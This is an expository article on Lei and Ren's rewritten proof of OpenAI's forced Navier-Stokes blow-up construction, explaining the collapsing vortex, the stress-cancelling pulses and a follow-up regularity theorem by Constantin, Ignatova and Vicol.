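Part I of Lei and Ren's version runs to about 180 pages and Part II to just over 100, compared with 166 for OpenAI's manuscript. Part I mainly rewrites two sections and three appendices that take up about 77 pages of the manuscript, so this half of the proof has more than doubled in length. Lei and Ren used AI tools to draft and polish the text, so it doesn't reliably show how much two people can work out unaided.

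Part I constructs the background flow, an axisymmetric vortex that collapses to a point. Part II adds the small oscillating flows, or pulses, that make the force smooth. OpenAI had already described the construction in general terms. Its announcement compares the lengthening vortex to spaghetti, and its manuscript has about four fairly clear pages of physical description near the start. Readers still have to connect that description with the estimates that follow, and Lei and Ren help most with this.

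### How the vortex shrinks

Lei and Ren set the viscosity to 1 and place the singularity at the origin at time t = 1. They describe a position by its distance r from a vertical axis and its height z. The velocity has three components: the swirl u^θ around the axis, the axial velocity u^z along it, and the radial velocity u^r, which is negative where fluid moves inward. Because the flow is axisymmetric, all three depend only on r, z and t.

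A common way to look for a singularity is to assume that the flow keeps its shape as it shrinks. One chooses a length λ that goes to zero at the singular time, measures positions in units of λ, and writes each velocity as a power of λ times a fixed profile. Anyone who finds the profile then knows the flow at every time. The background flow is of this kind, with two changes: its height shrinks slightly more slowly than its width, and λ varies with height as well as time. In Lei and Ren's notation,

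R = r²/(2λ²)

Z = z/λ^(1−δ)

1 − t = λ²(1 − Z²)

R measures distance from the axis, and Z measures height on a scale from −1 to 1. The third equation determines λ. On the mid-plane, z = 0, it gives λ = √(1 − t), and at other heights λ is larger. At t = 1 it gives Z = 1 or −1 wherever z isn't zero, so λ = |z|^(1/(1−δ)) there. The vortex therefore still has a positive width at every height except zero when the singularity forms. Its outline is then two cones with almost straight sides that touch at their tips, and the speed is infinite only at the point where they touch.

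To leading order, the velocities are

u^θ = λ^(−1−δ) U^θ(R, Z)

u^z = λ^(−1−δ) U^z(R, Z)

u^r = λ^(−1) U^r(R, Z)

The inflow has a different power of λ because the fluid is incompressible. Fluid that enters through the side of the vortex has to leave through the ends, so u^r divided by the width must be comparable to u^z divided by the height. Both ratios are of order λ^(−2). Given U^z, incompressibility determines U^r completely. The swirl determines the pressure, which has to supply the inward push that keeps the fluid turning in a circle. That leaves two profiles to find, U^θ and U^z.

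### An example with numbers

For example, suppose δ = 0.004 and every constant in the profiles is 1. When 1 − t = 10^(−6), the vortex has radius λ = 0.001 on the mid-plane. Its height is λ^0.996, about 3% greater than its radius. The swirl speed is λ^(−1.004), or about 1,028, and the inflow speed is 1,000. The same formulas give the other rows below.

| Time remaining | Radius | Height ÷ radius | Swirl speed | Energy of the core |
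|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 0.1 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.001 | 1.03 | 1,028 | 0.0011 |
| 10^(−30) | 10^(−15) | 1.15 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^(−15) |
| 10^(−150) | 10^(−75) | 2.00 | 2.0 × 10^75 | 7.9 × 10^(−75) |

The energy column, λ^(1−3δ), is the core's volume times its speed squared. OpenAI's manuscript also covers the energy that friction removes. The rate of loss in the core grows like λ^(−1−3δ), but so little time remains that the total loss is finite.

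The stretching is extremely slow. In this example the vortex becomes twice as tall as it is wide only when the time remaining has fallen to about 10^(−150), so OpenAI's comparison with spaghetti applies only in the limit. Ramani Duraiswami, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that the vortex resembled a flow between porous cylinders that he had studied in 1998, and he spent four days computing versions of it with Anthropic's Claude. In *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), he uses a δ of about 0.02, the largest that OpenAI's manuscript allows, and the ratio of height to radius is still only 1.4 when the time remaining is 10^(−15). In a real liquid, he estimates, vapour bubbles would form on the axis while the ratio was still within 12% of 1.

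Lei and Ren's actual δ is far smaller than 0.004. They require it to be below 1/200 and also below a small constant times P^(−4), where P is a number that sets the strength of the swirl (they write it with a star). Other conditions in the construction require P to be above 300,000, so δ is below 10^(−22). λ would then have to halve more than 10^22 times before the vortex was twice as tall as it is wide. The proof still needs δ to be positive, because the method for removing the smaller errors depends on it.

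### Core, annulus and exterior

The vortex has three regions, which Lei and Ren separate by fixed values of R.

In the core, nearest the axis, fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upward above the mid-plane and downward below it. On the axis, the axial velocity profile is U^z = 4Z + j, where j is a small positive number that biases the flow slightly upward. A parcel of fluid that moves inward with no torque on it keeps its angular momentum r·u^θ, so it circles faster, as a skater does when pulling in their arms. Viscosity carries angular momentum back outward. By OpenAI's estimates, the inflow and the radial viscosity both act over a time of order λ², so their effects stay comparable as the core shrinks. The number of turns the fluid makes in that time grows like λ^(−δ). The leading terms of the equations balance in the core without any force.

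The exterior, farthest from the axis, has only swirl. If one substitutes Lei and Ren's exterior profile into the formula for u^θ, every power of λ cancels and leaves

u^θ = C r^(−1−δ) H(4(1 − t)/r²),

where C is a constant and H is a smooth function with H(0) = 1. The height z doesn't appear. This swirl satisfies the heat equation for a circular flow exactly, which means that it changes only by viscous friction, and the pressure balances the circular motion. So the residual is zero and this region needs no force.

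At any fixed distance from the axis, the exterior flow approaches C r^(−1−δ) smoothly as t approaches 1. Lei and Ren can therefore fade the flow to zero away from the origin. This requires an extra force, but the flow is smooth up to time 1 where they do this, so the extra force is smooth too. They also fade the flow in over time, so the fluid is at rest until shortly before time 1. Neither change affects the flow near the singularity.

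The core and the exterior can't simply meet at some radius. Before t = 1, the exterior formula, continued inward, gives a swirl that grows like 1/r near the axis, whereas the swirl in the core is zero on the axis. So, as Duraiswami points out, neither flow is a continuation of the other. Lei and Ren place an annulus between them, where the profiles change gradually from one to the other and the equations no longer balance.

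The annulus is very wide. Lei and Ren build the outer part of the flow from eight successive intervals of R, one of which multiplies R by e^(13/μ), where μ is below 10^(−22). Duraiswami concluded that the annulus "lives at radii no computation reaches". The annulus still collapses to a point, because its range of R stays fixed while λ goes to zero.

### The force that the vortex alone would need

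In the annulus, the swirl and axial equations contain terms of order λ^(−3−δ) that don't cancel. With the example's constants and λ = 0.001, they leave a residual of about a billion. An outside force could in principle supply this residual at every moment before time 1, but the force would become infinite along with the speed, so the background flow alone does not prove the theorem. A theorem proved after the release also rules out a blow-up by the axisymmetric part alone.

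Lei and Ren write the singular part of the residual as the derivative of a stress. If N^θ and N^z are its swirl and axial components, the stresses T^θ and T^z satisfy

r² N^θ = −∂(r² T^θ)/∂r

r N^z = −∂(r T^z)/∂r

T^θ is the amount of swirl momentum per unit area that would have to flow outward across a cylinder of radius r for the equations to balance. T^z is the same quantity for axial momentum. Both are of order λ^(−2−δ), which is about a million in the example.

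The stress is zero in the core and again in the exterior. Integrating the two equations from the axis outward therefore gives

∫ r² N^θ dr = 0 and ∫ r N^z dr = 0

at each height. The first integral is proportional to the net torque on a thin horizontal slice of fluid, and the second to the net vertical push on it. Nothing from outside has to add momentum to the slice. Momentum only has to move from one radius to another within the annulus, and fluid can do that to itself if it contains the right small motions, which is the job of the pulses in Part II.

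So the background flow must leave a stress that vanishes outside the annulus and, inside it, points in directions that pulses can supply.

### Five integral conditions

It is difficult to make the stress vanish beyond the annulus because changing a profile near the axis can change the pressure, the radial velocity and the stress everywhere farther out. By incompressibility, the radial velocity at a given radius depends on all the axial flow nearer the axis. The pressure depends on the swirl in a similar way.

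Five integrals capture this dependence. Each is a running total at one height, from the axis out to some R.

| Integral from the axis outward | What it measures | Requirement far from the axis |
|---|---|---|
| ∫ √(2R) U^θ dR | Angular momentum | Grows in step with the exterior flow |
| ∫ U^z dR | Fluid moving upward | Zero |
| ∫ √(2R) U^θ U^z dR | Angular momentum carried upward | Zero |
| ∫ ((U^z)² − ½(U^θ)²) dR | Axial momentum carried upward, with the effect of pressure | Zero |
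| ∫ (U^θ)²/(2R) dR | Rise in pressure from the axis outward | Brings the pressure to zero |

These five are enough because of a short lemma in Part I. Suppose two flows have the same U^θ and U^z beyond some radius, the same pressure on the axis, and the same five totals at that radius. Then their pressures, radial velocities and stresses also agree beyond that radius. Lei and Ren can therefore rebuild the inner part of the vortex as they like without changing anything outside it, as long as they restore the five totals at each height.

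To restore them, they add small bumps to the profiles at different radii and adjust the size of each bump. The farther a bump is from the axis, the more it affects the angular momentum relative to the pressure, so two bumps in the swirl can correct both totals at once. In general, the sizes of the bumps must satisfy a system of linear equations with some quadratic terms added. Lei and Ren prove in half a page that the linear system has a solution if the bumps don't overlap and the totals weight distance by different powers. If the mismatch is small enough, a standard iteration then solves the full system.

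The fourth condition rules out a vortex with mirror symmetry about the mid-plane. It requires the integral of (U^z)² over a whole slice to equal half the integral of (U^θ)². If the flow above the mid-plane mirrored the flow below, U^z would be zero on the mid-plane and the condition would fail there, so fluid has to cross it. Duraiswami reached the same conclusion, and in his computations a core without mirror symmetry met the integral conditions to within 0.2%. He had to use a much weaker exterior flow than the proof's, so his results support the reasoning more than they test the actual construction. In Lei and Ren's version, a broad band of upward flow in the annulus supplies most of the necessary axial motion, and two much weaker bands farther out bring the net upward flow back to zero.

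The pressure condition seems circular, because solving for the core requires the pressure on the axis, which depends on the swirl at every radius, including in the core. Lei and Ren avoid this by starting with a temporary inner flow, in which U^θ is proportional to R^(1/10) and U^z = 4Z. It behaves wrongly at the axis, but its five totals are easy to calculate. They build outward from it to the exterior, calculate the axis pressure, and solve for a proper core with that pressure. Then they discard the temporary flow inside a radius they call R_useless, connect the new core to what remains, and add bumps until the five totals at that radius are the same as before.

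### Removing the rest of the residual

The stress accounts for the largest part of the residual. To get manageable equations for the profiles, Lei and Ren also leave out several other terms, such as the friction between fluid at different heights. These are smaller than the leading terms by a factor of about λ^(2δ), but they also become infinite as λ goes to zero.

They remove these errors with a sequence of corrections to the profiles, of relative size λ^(2δ), λ^(4δ), λ^(6δ) and so on. The profiles found so far determine the equations for the next correction, and at each stage another set of bumps restores the five totals. This step requires δ to be positive, because if δ were zero, λ^(2δ) would equal 1 and the corrections would never get smaller.

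In the example with δ = 0.004, each correction multiplies the error by λ^0.008. When λ = 0.001, that factor is about 0.95, so each correction reduces the error by only about 5%. The error starts at about λ^(−3), so it takes roughly 375 corrections before it stops growing as λ goes to zero. A smooth force also needs bounded derivatives of every order. Each derivative with respect to r multiplies the error by another factor of 1/λ, which takes about 125 more corrections to offset, so bounding all the derivatives takes infinitely many corrections.

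The sum of infinitely many corrections may not converge, so Lei and Ren switch on each correction only in a neighbourhood of the singular point, using smaller neighbourhoods for later corrections. At any point before time 1, only finitely many corrections are active. Close to the singularity, so many are active that the remaining error and all its derivatives go to zero faster than any power of λ, like the function e^(−1/x) near x = 0. The error can therefore be included in a smooth force. The only remaining obstacle is the stress in the annulus.

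This technique works for many problems with a small parameter, so it is one of the routine steps that Gómez-Serrano wanted separated from the new ones.

### A simpler model of the core

The clearest improvement in Part I is in the treatment of the core. The equations there are nonlinear, and because of the running totals, the flow at each radius depends on the flow at smaller radii. OpenAI's manuscript proves in an appendix that these equations have a suitable solution. Lei and Ren introduce a linear model solvable by hand and prove that the true core is close to the model's solution.

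The model relies on the core's being narrow and its swirl weak, in scaled units. Its edge is at R = 4/Λ, where Λ is a large number. Write F for U^θ/√(2R), which is the scaled rate at which fluid turns about the axis, and x for ΛR, so that the edge is at x = 4. The swirl is too weak to affect the pressure much within the core, and the axial velocity changes little across so narrow a region. To leading order F then satisfies

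2(x F″ + 2F′) = −cF,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to x, and c depends on height but not on x. The solution is the value of F on the axis multiplied by B(cx/2), where

B(q) = 1 − q/2 + q²/12 − q³/144 + …

This is a form of Bessel function, from the same family that describes the vibrations of a circular drum. At most heights c is close to 1, and at the edge of the core B(2) is about 0.28, so fluid there turns at about 28% of the rate of fluid next to the axis. The axial velocity in the model changes linearly with R. Lei and Ren show that the relative difference between the model and the true core is of order 1/Λ, which they can make as small as they need.

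We can see from the model why the axial profile contains the small number j. The pulses need strong shear at the edge of the core, meaning that neighbouring layers of fluid must move at sufficiently different rates. Where c is close to 1, the steep fall in the rate of turning provides this shear. But at one height c is almost zero and the fluid turns at nearly the same rate throughout the core, so the shear has to come from the axial velocity. If j were zero, this height would be the mid-plane, where by symmetry the axial velocity doesn't vary with R either, and there would be almost no shear. A positive j moves this height to about Z = −j/4.5, where the pressure changes with height, and this makes the axial velocity vary enough with R to provide the shear.

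OpenAI's manuscript gives the same reason for the asymmetry, but in words, well before the calculations. In Part I, a reader can calculate both kinds of shear from two explicit formulas and see that at least one of them is large enough at every height. The rest of the argument about the core shows that the true flow is close enough to the model. The model separates the idea from the estimates, which readers of the manuscript had found hardest to do.

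Lei and Ren explain the annulus in a similar way, though they have no comparable shortcut for it. For each interval they give the purpose, the constants still free, and the claims they have yet to prove. For example, they explain why the swirl falls off steeply, as R^(−3/2), in one interval shortly before the exterior. The exterior swirl fades so slowly that its contribution to the fourth integral would otherwise be proportional to 1/δ, and the steep interval reduces this contribution by a factor of (δ/2)^8. They also drop one of OpenAI's steps. The manuscript inserts the exact exterior flow and then corrects the totals separately. Lei and Ren include that flow in the calculation from the start, so the bumps they already need also make the correction.

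## The rewritten proof, second half: waves that cancel the leftover force

At the end of Part I, the collapsing vortex still requires a transfer of momentum between different radii in the annulus. The stress (T^θ, T^z) gives the required rate of transfer for each component. In Part II, Lei and Ren add small, rapidly oscillating flows, called pulses, that transfer this momentum.

Readers can start with Part II because its main theorem assumes only six properties of the background flow, listed at the start of that part. They include where the stress is nonzero and how fast the velocities grow. Any other vortex with these six properties would therefore also lead to a blow-up with a smooth force.

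### How a wave with zero average moves momentum

Suppose a pulse has radial velocity w^r = a cos φ and swirl w^θ = b cos φ, where φ goes through a whole number of cycles around the axis. Both velocities average to zero around the ring, but their product, ab cos²φ, averages to ab/2.

If a and b are positive, fluid moves outward where the cosine is positive, carrying more swirl than its surroundings. Where the cosine is negative, fluid moves inward and carries less swirl than its surroundings. Both movements shift angular momentum outward, although the average outward flow of fluid is zero.

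Lei and Ren define the averaged flux of a flow w as

C(w) = (⟨w^r w^θ⟩, ⟨w^r w^z⟩),

where the brackets mean an average around the axis and over the rapid switching on and off of the pulses. The first component is the outward transport of swirl momentum, and the second is the outward transport of axial momentum. Adding w to the background flow adds the derivative of this flux to the residual. The background's own residual contains the same derivative of the stress with a minus sign, so the two cancel if C(w) equals the stress.

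A wave of constant strength exerts no force, because as much momentum leaves each region as enters it. The fluid in such a wave moves along the crests, so the wave doesn't advect itself. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* recounts that Alex Craik and William Criminale used this fact in 1986 to construct exact waves of any size on simple background flows. A pulse pushes on the vortex only because the pulse's strength varies with radius.

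### How large and how fine the pulses are

Lei and Ren divide the flow near the singularity into numbered bands. In band k, λ is within a factor of two of 2^(−k), and the stress is of order 2^((2+δ)k). Since the flux is quadratic in the pulse's velocity, that velocity must be of order 2^((1+δ/2)k).

The wavelength follows from comparing shear with viscosity. Shear amplifies a pulse at a rate of about the vortex's speed divided by its radius, which is 2^((1+δ)k) × 2^k = 2^((2+δ)k). Viscosity damps the pulse at a rate of about one over the wavelength squared. The two rates are comparable when the wavelength is about 2^(−(1+δ/2)k).

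| | Vortex | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2^((1+δ)k) | 2^((1+δ/2)k) |
| Length | 2^(−k) (radius) | 2^(−(1+δ/2)k) (wavelength) |
| Time | 2^(−2k) (collapse) | 2^(−(2+δ)k) (growth or damping) |

These sizes leave out powers of k, which matter much less than powers of 2^k. The pulses are weaker, finer and faster than the vortex, but only because δ is positive. In the earlier example with δ = 0.004 and λ = 0.001, a pulse would have a speed of about 1,014, and the swirl 1,028. The pulses become ten times weaker than the vortex only when λ falls to 10^(−500). Lei and Ren therefore use them only for sufficiently large k, very close to the singularity.

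### The life of one pulse

The growth of a pulse depends on F, the scaled rate at which fluid turns about the axis, and the shear S = (S^θ, S^z), both measured at the pulse's location. S^θ is the change in the turning rate with radius, multiplied by the radius, and S^z is the change in the axial velocity with radius. In the example F = 1/4 and S = (−1, 0), fluid farther out turns more slowly and the axial velocity doesn't vary with radius.

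Consider first a wave with horizontal crests, in which the fluid moves only horizontally. Let a be the size of its outward velocity and b the size of its extra swirl. Ignoring viscosity, and measuring time in units of 2^(−(2+δ)k), they satisfy

da/dt = 2F b = b/2

db/dt = −(2F + S^θ) a = a/2

The first equation holds because fluid that turns faster than its surroundings moves outward. The second holds because fluid that moves outward keeps its angular momentum, and so has more than the fluid already there. Each effect strengthens the other, so a and b grow like e^(t/2).

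In the actual construction, the crests are tilted, and the vortex tilts them further because the wave pattern varies around the axis and fluid nearer the axis carries its part of the pattern around faster. The tilt, s, is the ratio of the wave's radial frequency to its vertical frequency. In the example, the growth rate is 1/(2√(1 + s²)), so it falls as the tilt increases. Viscous damping increases in proportion to 1 + s², because the radial wavelength gets shorter.

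Lei and Ren choose the wavelength so that growth and damping are equal at the midpoint of the pulse. With a tilt of 4/3 there, their formulas give the following rates.

| Point in the pulse | Tilt | Growth rate | Damping rate | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.16 | +0.26 |
| Midpoint | 1.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| End | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.54 | −0.32 |

The whole interval lasts about k² units of time, but the pulse is near full strength for only about k of them. At both ends of the interval, the pulse is about e^(−ck²) times its peak size, for some positive constant c. Since λ is about 2^(−k), that factor is smaller than any fixed power of λ, so Lei and Ren can switch the pulse on and off at the ends and include the resulting error in the smooth force. In OpenAI's physical description, an exponentially small outside force starts each pulse, and the shear of the vortex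 supplies the energy for its growth.

### Which stresses the pulses can supply

A pulse that grows in this way cannot carry momentum in an arbitrary direction. Its fluid moves along the crests, which makes its axial velocity s times its radial velocity. The growing solution also has a definite ratio of swirl to radial velocity, which in the example is √(1 + s²). Its flux (T^θ, T^z) therefore points in the direction

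(√(1 + s²), s).

Lei and Ren use two families of pulses, with opposite tilts M and −M at the midpoint. For M = 4/3 the two flux directions are (5, 4) and (5, −4). Making a pulse g times stronger multiplies its flux by g², which can't be negative. The available stresses are therefore the combinations of the two directions with non-negative weights. They form a wedge in the plane, called a cone.

For the stress (1, 0.5), the weights are 0.1625 on (5, 4) and 0.0375 on (5, −4). Both are positive, so the pulses can supply this stress. For the stress (1, 2), the weights are 0.35 and −0.15. The pulses can't supply this stress, because each weight has to be the square of a real number and −0.15 is negative.

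Changing the tilt doesn't help with (1, 2), because the ratio of the two flux components is s/√(1 + s²), which is always between −1 and 1. With this F and S, pulses can supply exactly the stresses with T^θ > 0 and |T^z| < T^θ, if M is large enough.

For a general vortex, with T short for (T^θ, T^z), Lei and Ren's cone condition is

T·S < 0, κ > 2, and (κ − 2)(T·S^⊥)² < 2(T·S)²,

where κ = −|S|²/(F S^θ) and S^⊥ = (−S^z, S^θ) is the shear turned through a right angle. In the example κ = 4, T·S = −T^θ and T·S^⊥ = −T^z, so the condition reduces to the one just found.

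The inequality T·S < 0 follows from the pulse's energy balance. The shear supplies energy to a pulse at the rate −C(w)·S, so a pulse can grow only if its flux points broadly against the shear. Such a pulse carries momentum from faster layers to slower ones, as friction would.

When κ > 2, the vortex is unstable enough to amplify pulses. If S^z = 0, the inequality means angular momentum decreases with radius, which is Lord Rayleigh's classical condition for instability in a swirling flow. Axial shear can make up for weak rotational shear. For example, with F = 1/4, κ is only 0.8 when S = (−0.2, 0), but it rises to 4 when S = (−0.2, 0.4). Part I gives the core its slight upward bias so that axial shear can do this near the mid-plane.

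The background stress doesn't satisfy the cone condition everywhere at first, so Lei and Ren finish building the leading flow in Part I by adding a fine ripple to the velocities in part of the annulus. A ripple with N oscillations and height 1/N barely changes the velocities, but it changes their slopes, and therefore the shear, by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. They choose the ripple so that the stress lies inside the cone at every radius where it isn't zero, then restore the five integrals from Part I.

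### Supplying a steady stress in bursts

The vortex needs the stress at all times, but each pulse is brief and covers only a small range of radii, so Lei and Ren fill the annulus with many pulses. But if two pulses overlapped, the product of their velocities would add an unwanted flux.

To prevent this, the proof uses a point that moves over a square with its opposite edges joined. The point's position depends on time and distance from the axis. Each pulse is on only where and when a suitably magnified copy of this point lies in the pulse's own small rectangle. The rectangles are chosen so that neighbouring pulses are never on at the same place and time.

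The flux averaged over the square exactly equals the stress. A pulse is near full strength for only about 1/k of its interval, so its squared amplitude must be about k times what a steady wave would need.

At any one moment, the flux is too large or too small. This imbalance averages to zero over the square and changes very quickly, so a small extra velocity can cancel it. Lei and Ren find that velocity by solving Nφ = F, the equation Bastounis and colleagues had used to compare the manuscript with the Lean code. In that equation, (√2 − 1, 1) is the direction in which the point moves over time.

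The pulses must also be smooth at the edges of the annulus. The strength of a pulse is the square root of its weight, and the square root of a smooth function isn't always smooth. For example, the square root of x² is |x|, which has a corner at zero. Near each edge, the stress from Part I fades like e^(−c/x²), where x is roughly proportional to the distance from that edge. The square root of this function is e^(−c/(2x²)), which is also smooth, with all its derivatives equal to zero at the edge.

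### Repeating the corrections

The first pulses cancel the average stress but leave other errors in the equations. Some of these are as large as the force that the pulses cancelled, so they also become infinite. Lei and Ren remove the errors in stages. After an initial round of adjustments, they change the velocity four times in each stage and then the pressure once.

1. New pulses cancel the part of the remaining force that varies around the axis. They obey the same equation as the first pulses, except that the remaining force drives them and they start from zero.
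2. Small changes to the strengths of the first pulses supply whatever average stress is still missing.
3. A rapidly varying axisymmetric flow absorbs the imbalance between the bursts and their average.
4. Small axisymmetric bumps reduce the errors in the integral conditions that keep the stress and pressure corrections inside the annulus.
5. A new pressure cancels nearly all of the remaining radial force that is the same all the way around the axis.

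The stress needed in step 2 can lie outside the cone. If a pulse's strength changes from g to g + v, where v is small, its square becomes g² + 2gv + v². The term 2gv has the same sign as v, so the correction can increase or decrease the flux. Because the two flux directions aren't parallel, combinations of such changes can produce a small stress in any direction.

In the example, suppose that after matching (1, 0.5) the pulses must supply an extra (−0.001, 0.002), which is outside the cone. The weights change by 0.00015 and −0.00035, from 0.1625 and 0.0375 to 0.16265 and 0.03715, and both stay positive. Lei and Ren match the extra stress with only the term 2gv and leave the much smaller v² for the next stage.

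Every correction also interacts with the existing flow and creates new errors. Multiplying two waves, for instance, produces waves of higher frequency, so the highest frequency allowed, relative to the first pulses, doubles at each stage. Lei and Ren show that the bound on the total error still improves by a factor of about λ^(δ/10) per stage.

This improvement is very slow. If δ = 0.004 and λ = 0.001, each stage reduces the bound by about 0.3%. The bound on the force keeps growing as λ goes to zero until about 7,500 stages are complete, and each derivative in space requires about 2,500 more. This is too slow for a useful computer simulation of the flow, but the proof requires only that the improvement continue indefinitely.

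Lei and Ren combine the infinitely many stages with the technique from Part I, so the remaining force and all its derivatives go to zero at the singular point faster than any power of λ. Everywhere else, the flow is smooth up to time 1, so the force is too. They can therefore extend the force smoothly past time 1 and fade it to zero.

The corrections don't remove the blow-up, because they stay inside the annulus. Lei and Ren measure the speed on a shrinking circle just outside the annulus, with radius proportional to √(1 − t). The exact formula for the exterior swirl gives a speed there proportional to (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2). OpenAI measures the speed on a circle inside the core, where the corresponding formula has a small error term.

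### What Lei and Ren simplified

Part II makes two larger changes to OpenAI's argument. OpenAI chooses the first pulses to match only the leading part of the background stress and leaves the rest to later corrections, whereas Lei and Ren match the whole stress at once. They can do this because the cone condition holds with some margin, so the smaller parts of the stress don't push it outside the cone.

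The other change is when the pressure is calculated. OpenAI's manuscript recalculates it after each operation in a correction cycle, which changes the axial force that the next operation has to deal with. Lei and Ren make all four velocity corrections first, then calculate the axisymmetric pressure once at the end of the stage.

Both changes give the reader less to keep track of, but neither alters the mechanism. The two versions also reduce the error by the same factor per cycle, λ^(δ/10) in Lei and Ren's notation. Part II has nothing comparable to Part I's solvable model of the core.

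### Older ideas in the construction

Lei and Ren connect the proof with two subjects already known to specialists. The first is short-wave instability. In 1991, Lifschitz and Hameiri, and separately Friedlander and Vishik, showed how to study a rapidly oscillating disturbance by following its wave direction and velocity along the background flow. The equation for a single pulse is of this kind. The second is vortex instability. For a vortex that doesn't change along its axis, the condition κ > 2 is equivalent to an instability criterion that Leibovich and Stewartson published in 1983.

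The other subject is convex integration, in which mathematicians add finer and finer oscillations to a flow so that their averaged products supply a missing stress. Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed it for the Euler equations. In 2019, Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used it to show that weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with finite energy need not be unique.

In convex integration, mathematicians have considerable freedom to design the oscillations. Sara Daneri and Székelyhidi, for example, constructed flows that supply any prescribed stress of a broad type called positive-definite. The vortex determines how OpenAI's pulses evolve, so they can supply only the stresses in the cone. Some earlier authors also concentrated their oscillations in time, but they imposed the timing, whereas here it results from growth followed by damping. The construction also differs from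 that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who used layers that each amplify a finer one.

OpenAI's manuscript already cited several of these works, including both 1991 papers and Daneri and Székelyhidi's. Lei and Ren add others, such as Leibovich and Stewartson's, and explain how the pulses differ from the oscillations in convex integration, so an expert in either subject can recognize part of the argument and concentrate on the rest.

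### How far this answers the readers' complaints

The mechanism is now reasonably easy to find, because Lei and Ren explain it in about three pages near the start of Part II. The list of six properties shows what the rest of the proof requires of the vortex. OpenAI's manuscript also describes the pulses clearly and has two flow charts that link each stage to its propositions, but Lei and Ren get from the description to the calculations sooner. For example, they derive the cone condition directly from the equation for one growing pulse.

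Lei and Ren also explain more about how each result is used. For example, their bound for Nφ = F loses three derivatives instead of OpenAI's four, but readers don't need to remember the exact number. Lei and Ren point out that the loss is finite, so a smooth F gives a smooth φ, and they identify the later step that needs this solution.

Lei and Ren only partly meet Gómez-Serrano's request to separate routine steps from new ones. The comparison with earlier work helps readers who know that work, but they don't mark which steps are new. About half of Part II covers the corrections after the first pulses, and much of that half is estimates that repeat a few methods. Lei and Ren suggest following only the first stage on a first reading.

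These pages are still dense. A typical bound has an exponent such as 1.1 + 0.1j − 2·10^(−5), where j is the stage number, and anyone checking the proof has to follow such exponents from step to step. A reader who only wants to know why the force can stay smooth can skip most of these exponents.

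## New theorems that came from studying the proof

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) examined which parts of OpenAI's blow-up construction are necessary within weeks of its release. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, they identified two features of the flow and proved that no flow with both can blow up if the force is analytic. A force of zero is analytic, so an unforced blow-up cannot have both features either.

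### The two features

The first feature is how fast the angular mean of the velocity grows. This mean is the axisymmetric flow left after averaging around the axis. Averaging removes the pulses, so the mean is close to the background flow. If τ is the time remaining, the mean inflow is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2), and the mean swirl and axial velocity are at most a constant times τ^(−(1+δ)/2), where the theorem allows any δ between 0 and 1. Each radial derivative raises these bounds by a factor of τ^(−1/2). Each axial derivative raises them by the smaller factor τ^(−(1−δ)/2), because the vortex is taller than it is wide.

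The second feature is that the whole flow, not just its mean, is exactly axisymmetric near the singular point. OpenAI's pulses stay in the annulus, so there are none in the core. The core shrinks to a point, but the theorem requires only that, at each time before the singularity, the flow be axisymmetric in some ball around that point, however small.

The theorem also requires that the force and its first two derivatives stay bounded up to the singular time, and that the force be analytic in space at each earlier time. OpenAI's force meets only the first condition.

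### How symmetry spreads from the core

The first half of the argument uses a theorem that Kahane published in 1969, which shows that an analytic force makes the velocity analytic in space at every time before the blow-up. The velocity in any small region therefore determines the velocity throughout a larger ball around the singular point.

Suppose we rotate the whole flow about the axis by any angle and subtract the result from the original. The difference is zero in the core, because the flow there is axisymmetric. Since the difference is analytic, it must be zero throughout the ball. The flow is therefore axisymmetric throughout the ball, so the annulus can't contain any pulses.

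OpenAI's flow avoids this because its pulses fade smoothly to nothing at the edge of the annulus, which an analytic velocity cannot do.

### Why an axisymmetric flow cannot collapse this way

The remaining step is to show that an axisymmetric flow within these growth bounds cannot blow up. In 2009, Chen, Strain, Tsai and Yau ruled out axisymmetric singularities in which the speed grows no faster than τ^(−1/2). The speed in OpenAI's vortex grows slightly faster, so the 2009 result does not cover it.

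The difficulty for OpenAI's vortex is angular momentum, r·u^θ. In an axisymmetric flow, pressure exerts no torque about the axis, and friction only spreads angular momentum out. The largest value near the singular point can therefore grow only if the force adds angular momentum or some enters from farther out, and Constantin and colleagues show that both contributions stay bounded. But in the core of OpenAI's vortex, angular momentum grows without limit, like τ^(−δ/2). This growth is slow, at the same rate as the vortex's height grows relative to its width, but it would still be impossible without the pulses, which move angular momentum between radii.

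The theorem has to cover every flow within the bounds, including those with much weaker swirl, so the proof uses the rate at which the vortex stretches along its axis. At the centre of OpenAI's vortex, this rate, ∂u^z/∂z, is 4/τ, so τ times the rate is always 4. Constantin and colleagues prove that in an axisymmetric flow the corresponding product must tend to zero everywhere near the singular point.

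Suppose it doesn't. Then there are times approaching the singular time, each with a point where τ times the rate of stretching (or a similar measure of the inflow) is above some fixed positive number. At each of these times, we can magnify the flow near the chosen point so that its natural width and height both become 1, and rescale time so that the time remaining is also 1. The magnified flows have longer and longer histories, and a sequence of them approaches a limiting flow that has existed forever.

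Magnification changes the terms of the equations by different factors:

| Quantity | Factor after magnification | Value for δ = 0.004, τ = 10^(−150) |
|---|---|---|
| Friction between fluid at different radii | 1 | 1 |
| Friction between fluid at different heights | τ^δ | 0.25 |
| Angular momentum | τ^(δ/2) | 0.50 |
| Effect of the force on vorticity | τ^((5+δ)/2) | about 10^(−375) |

The last three factors tend to zero, two of them extremely slowly. The limiting flow therefore has no force and no effect from swirl, and the only friction left is between fluid at different radii.

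Swirl can make fluid roll over, as in a smoke ring, because it pushes fluid outward more strongly at heights where the swirl is stronger. Without swirl, nothing creates new rolling motion. The flow only carries existing rolling motion along while friction spreads it out, so a suitable measure of the rolling motion's strength never rises above its earlier maximum. The growth bounds imply that this maximum is arbitrarily small far enough back in time, so the limiting flow has no rolling motion at any time.

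In the magnified coordinates, this means the vertical velocity at height Z is the same at every radius. If this velocity, W(Z), increases with height, fluid has to flow in from the sides to replace what leaves, and by incompressibility the radial velocity at radius R is −(R/2)W′(Z). This grows in proportion to R, but the bounds keep the inflow below one fixed number at every radius. So W′ must be zero, and the limiting flow doesn't stretch at all. That contradicts the choice of points where the stretching was strong.

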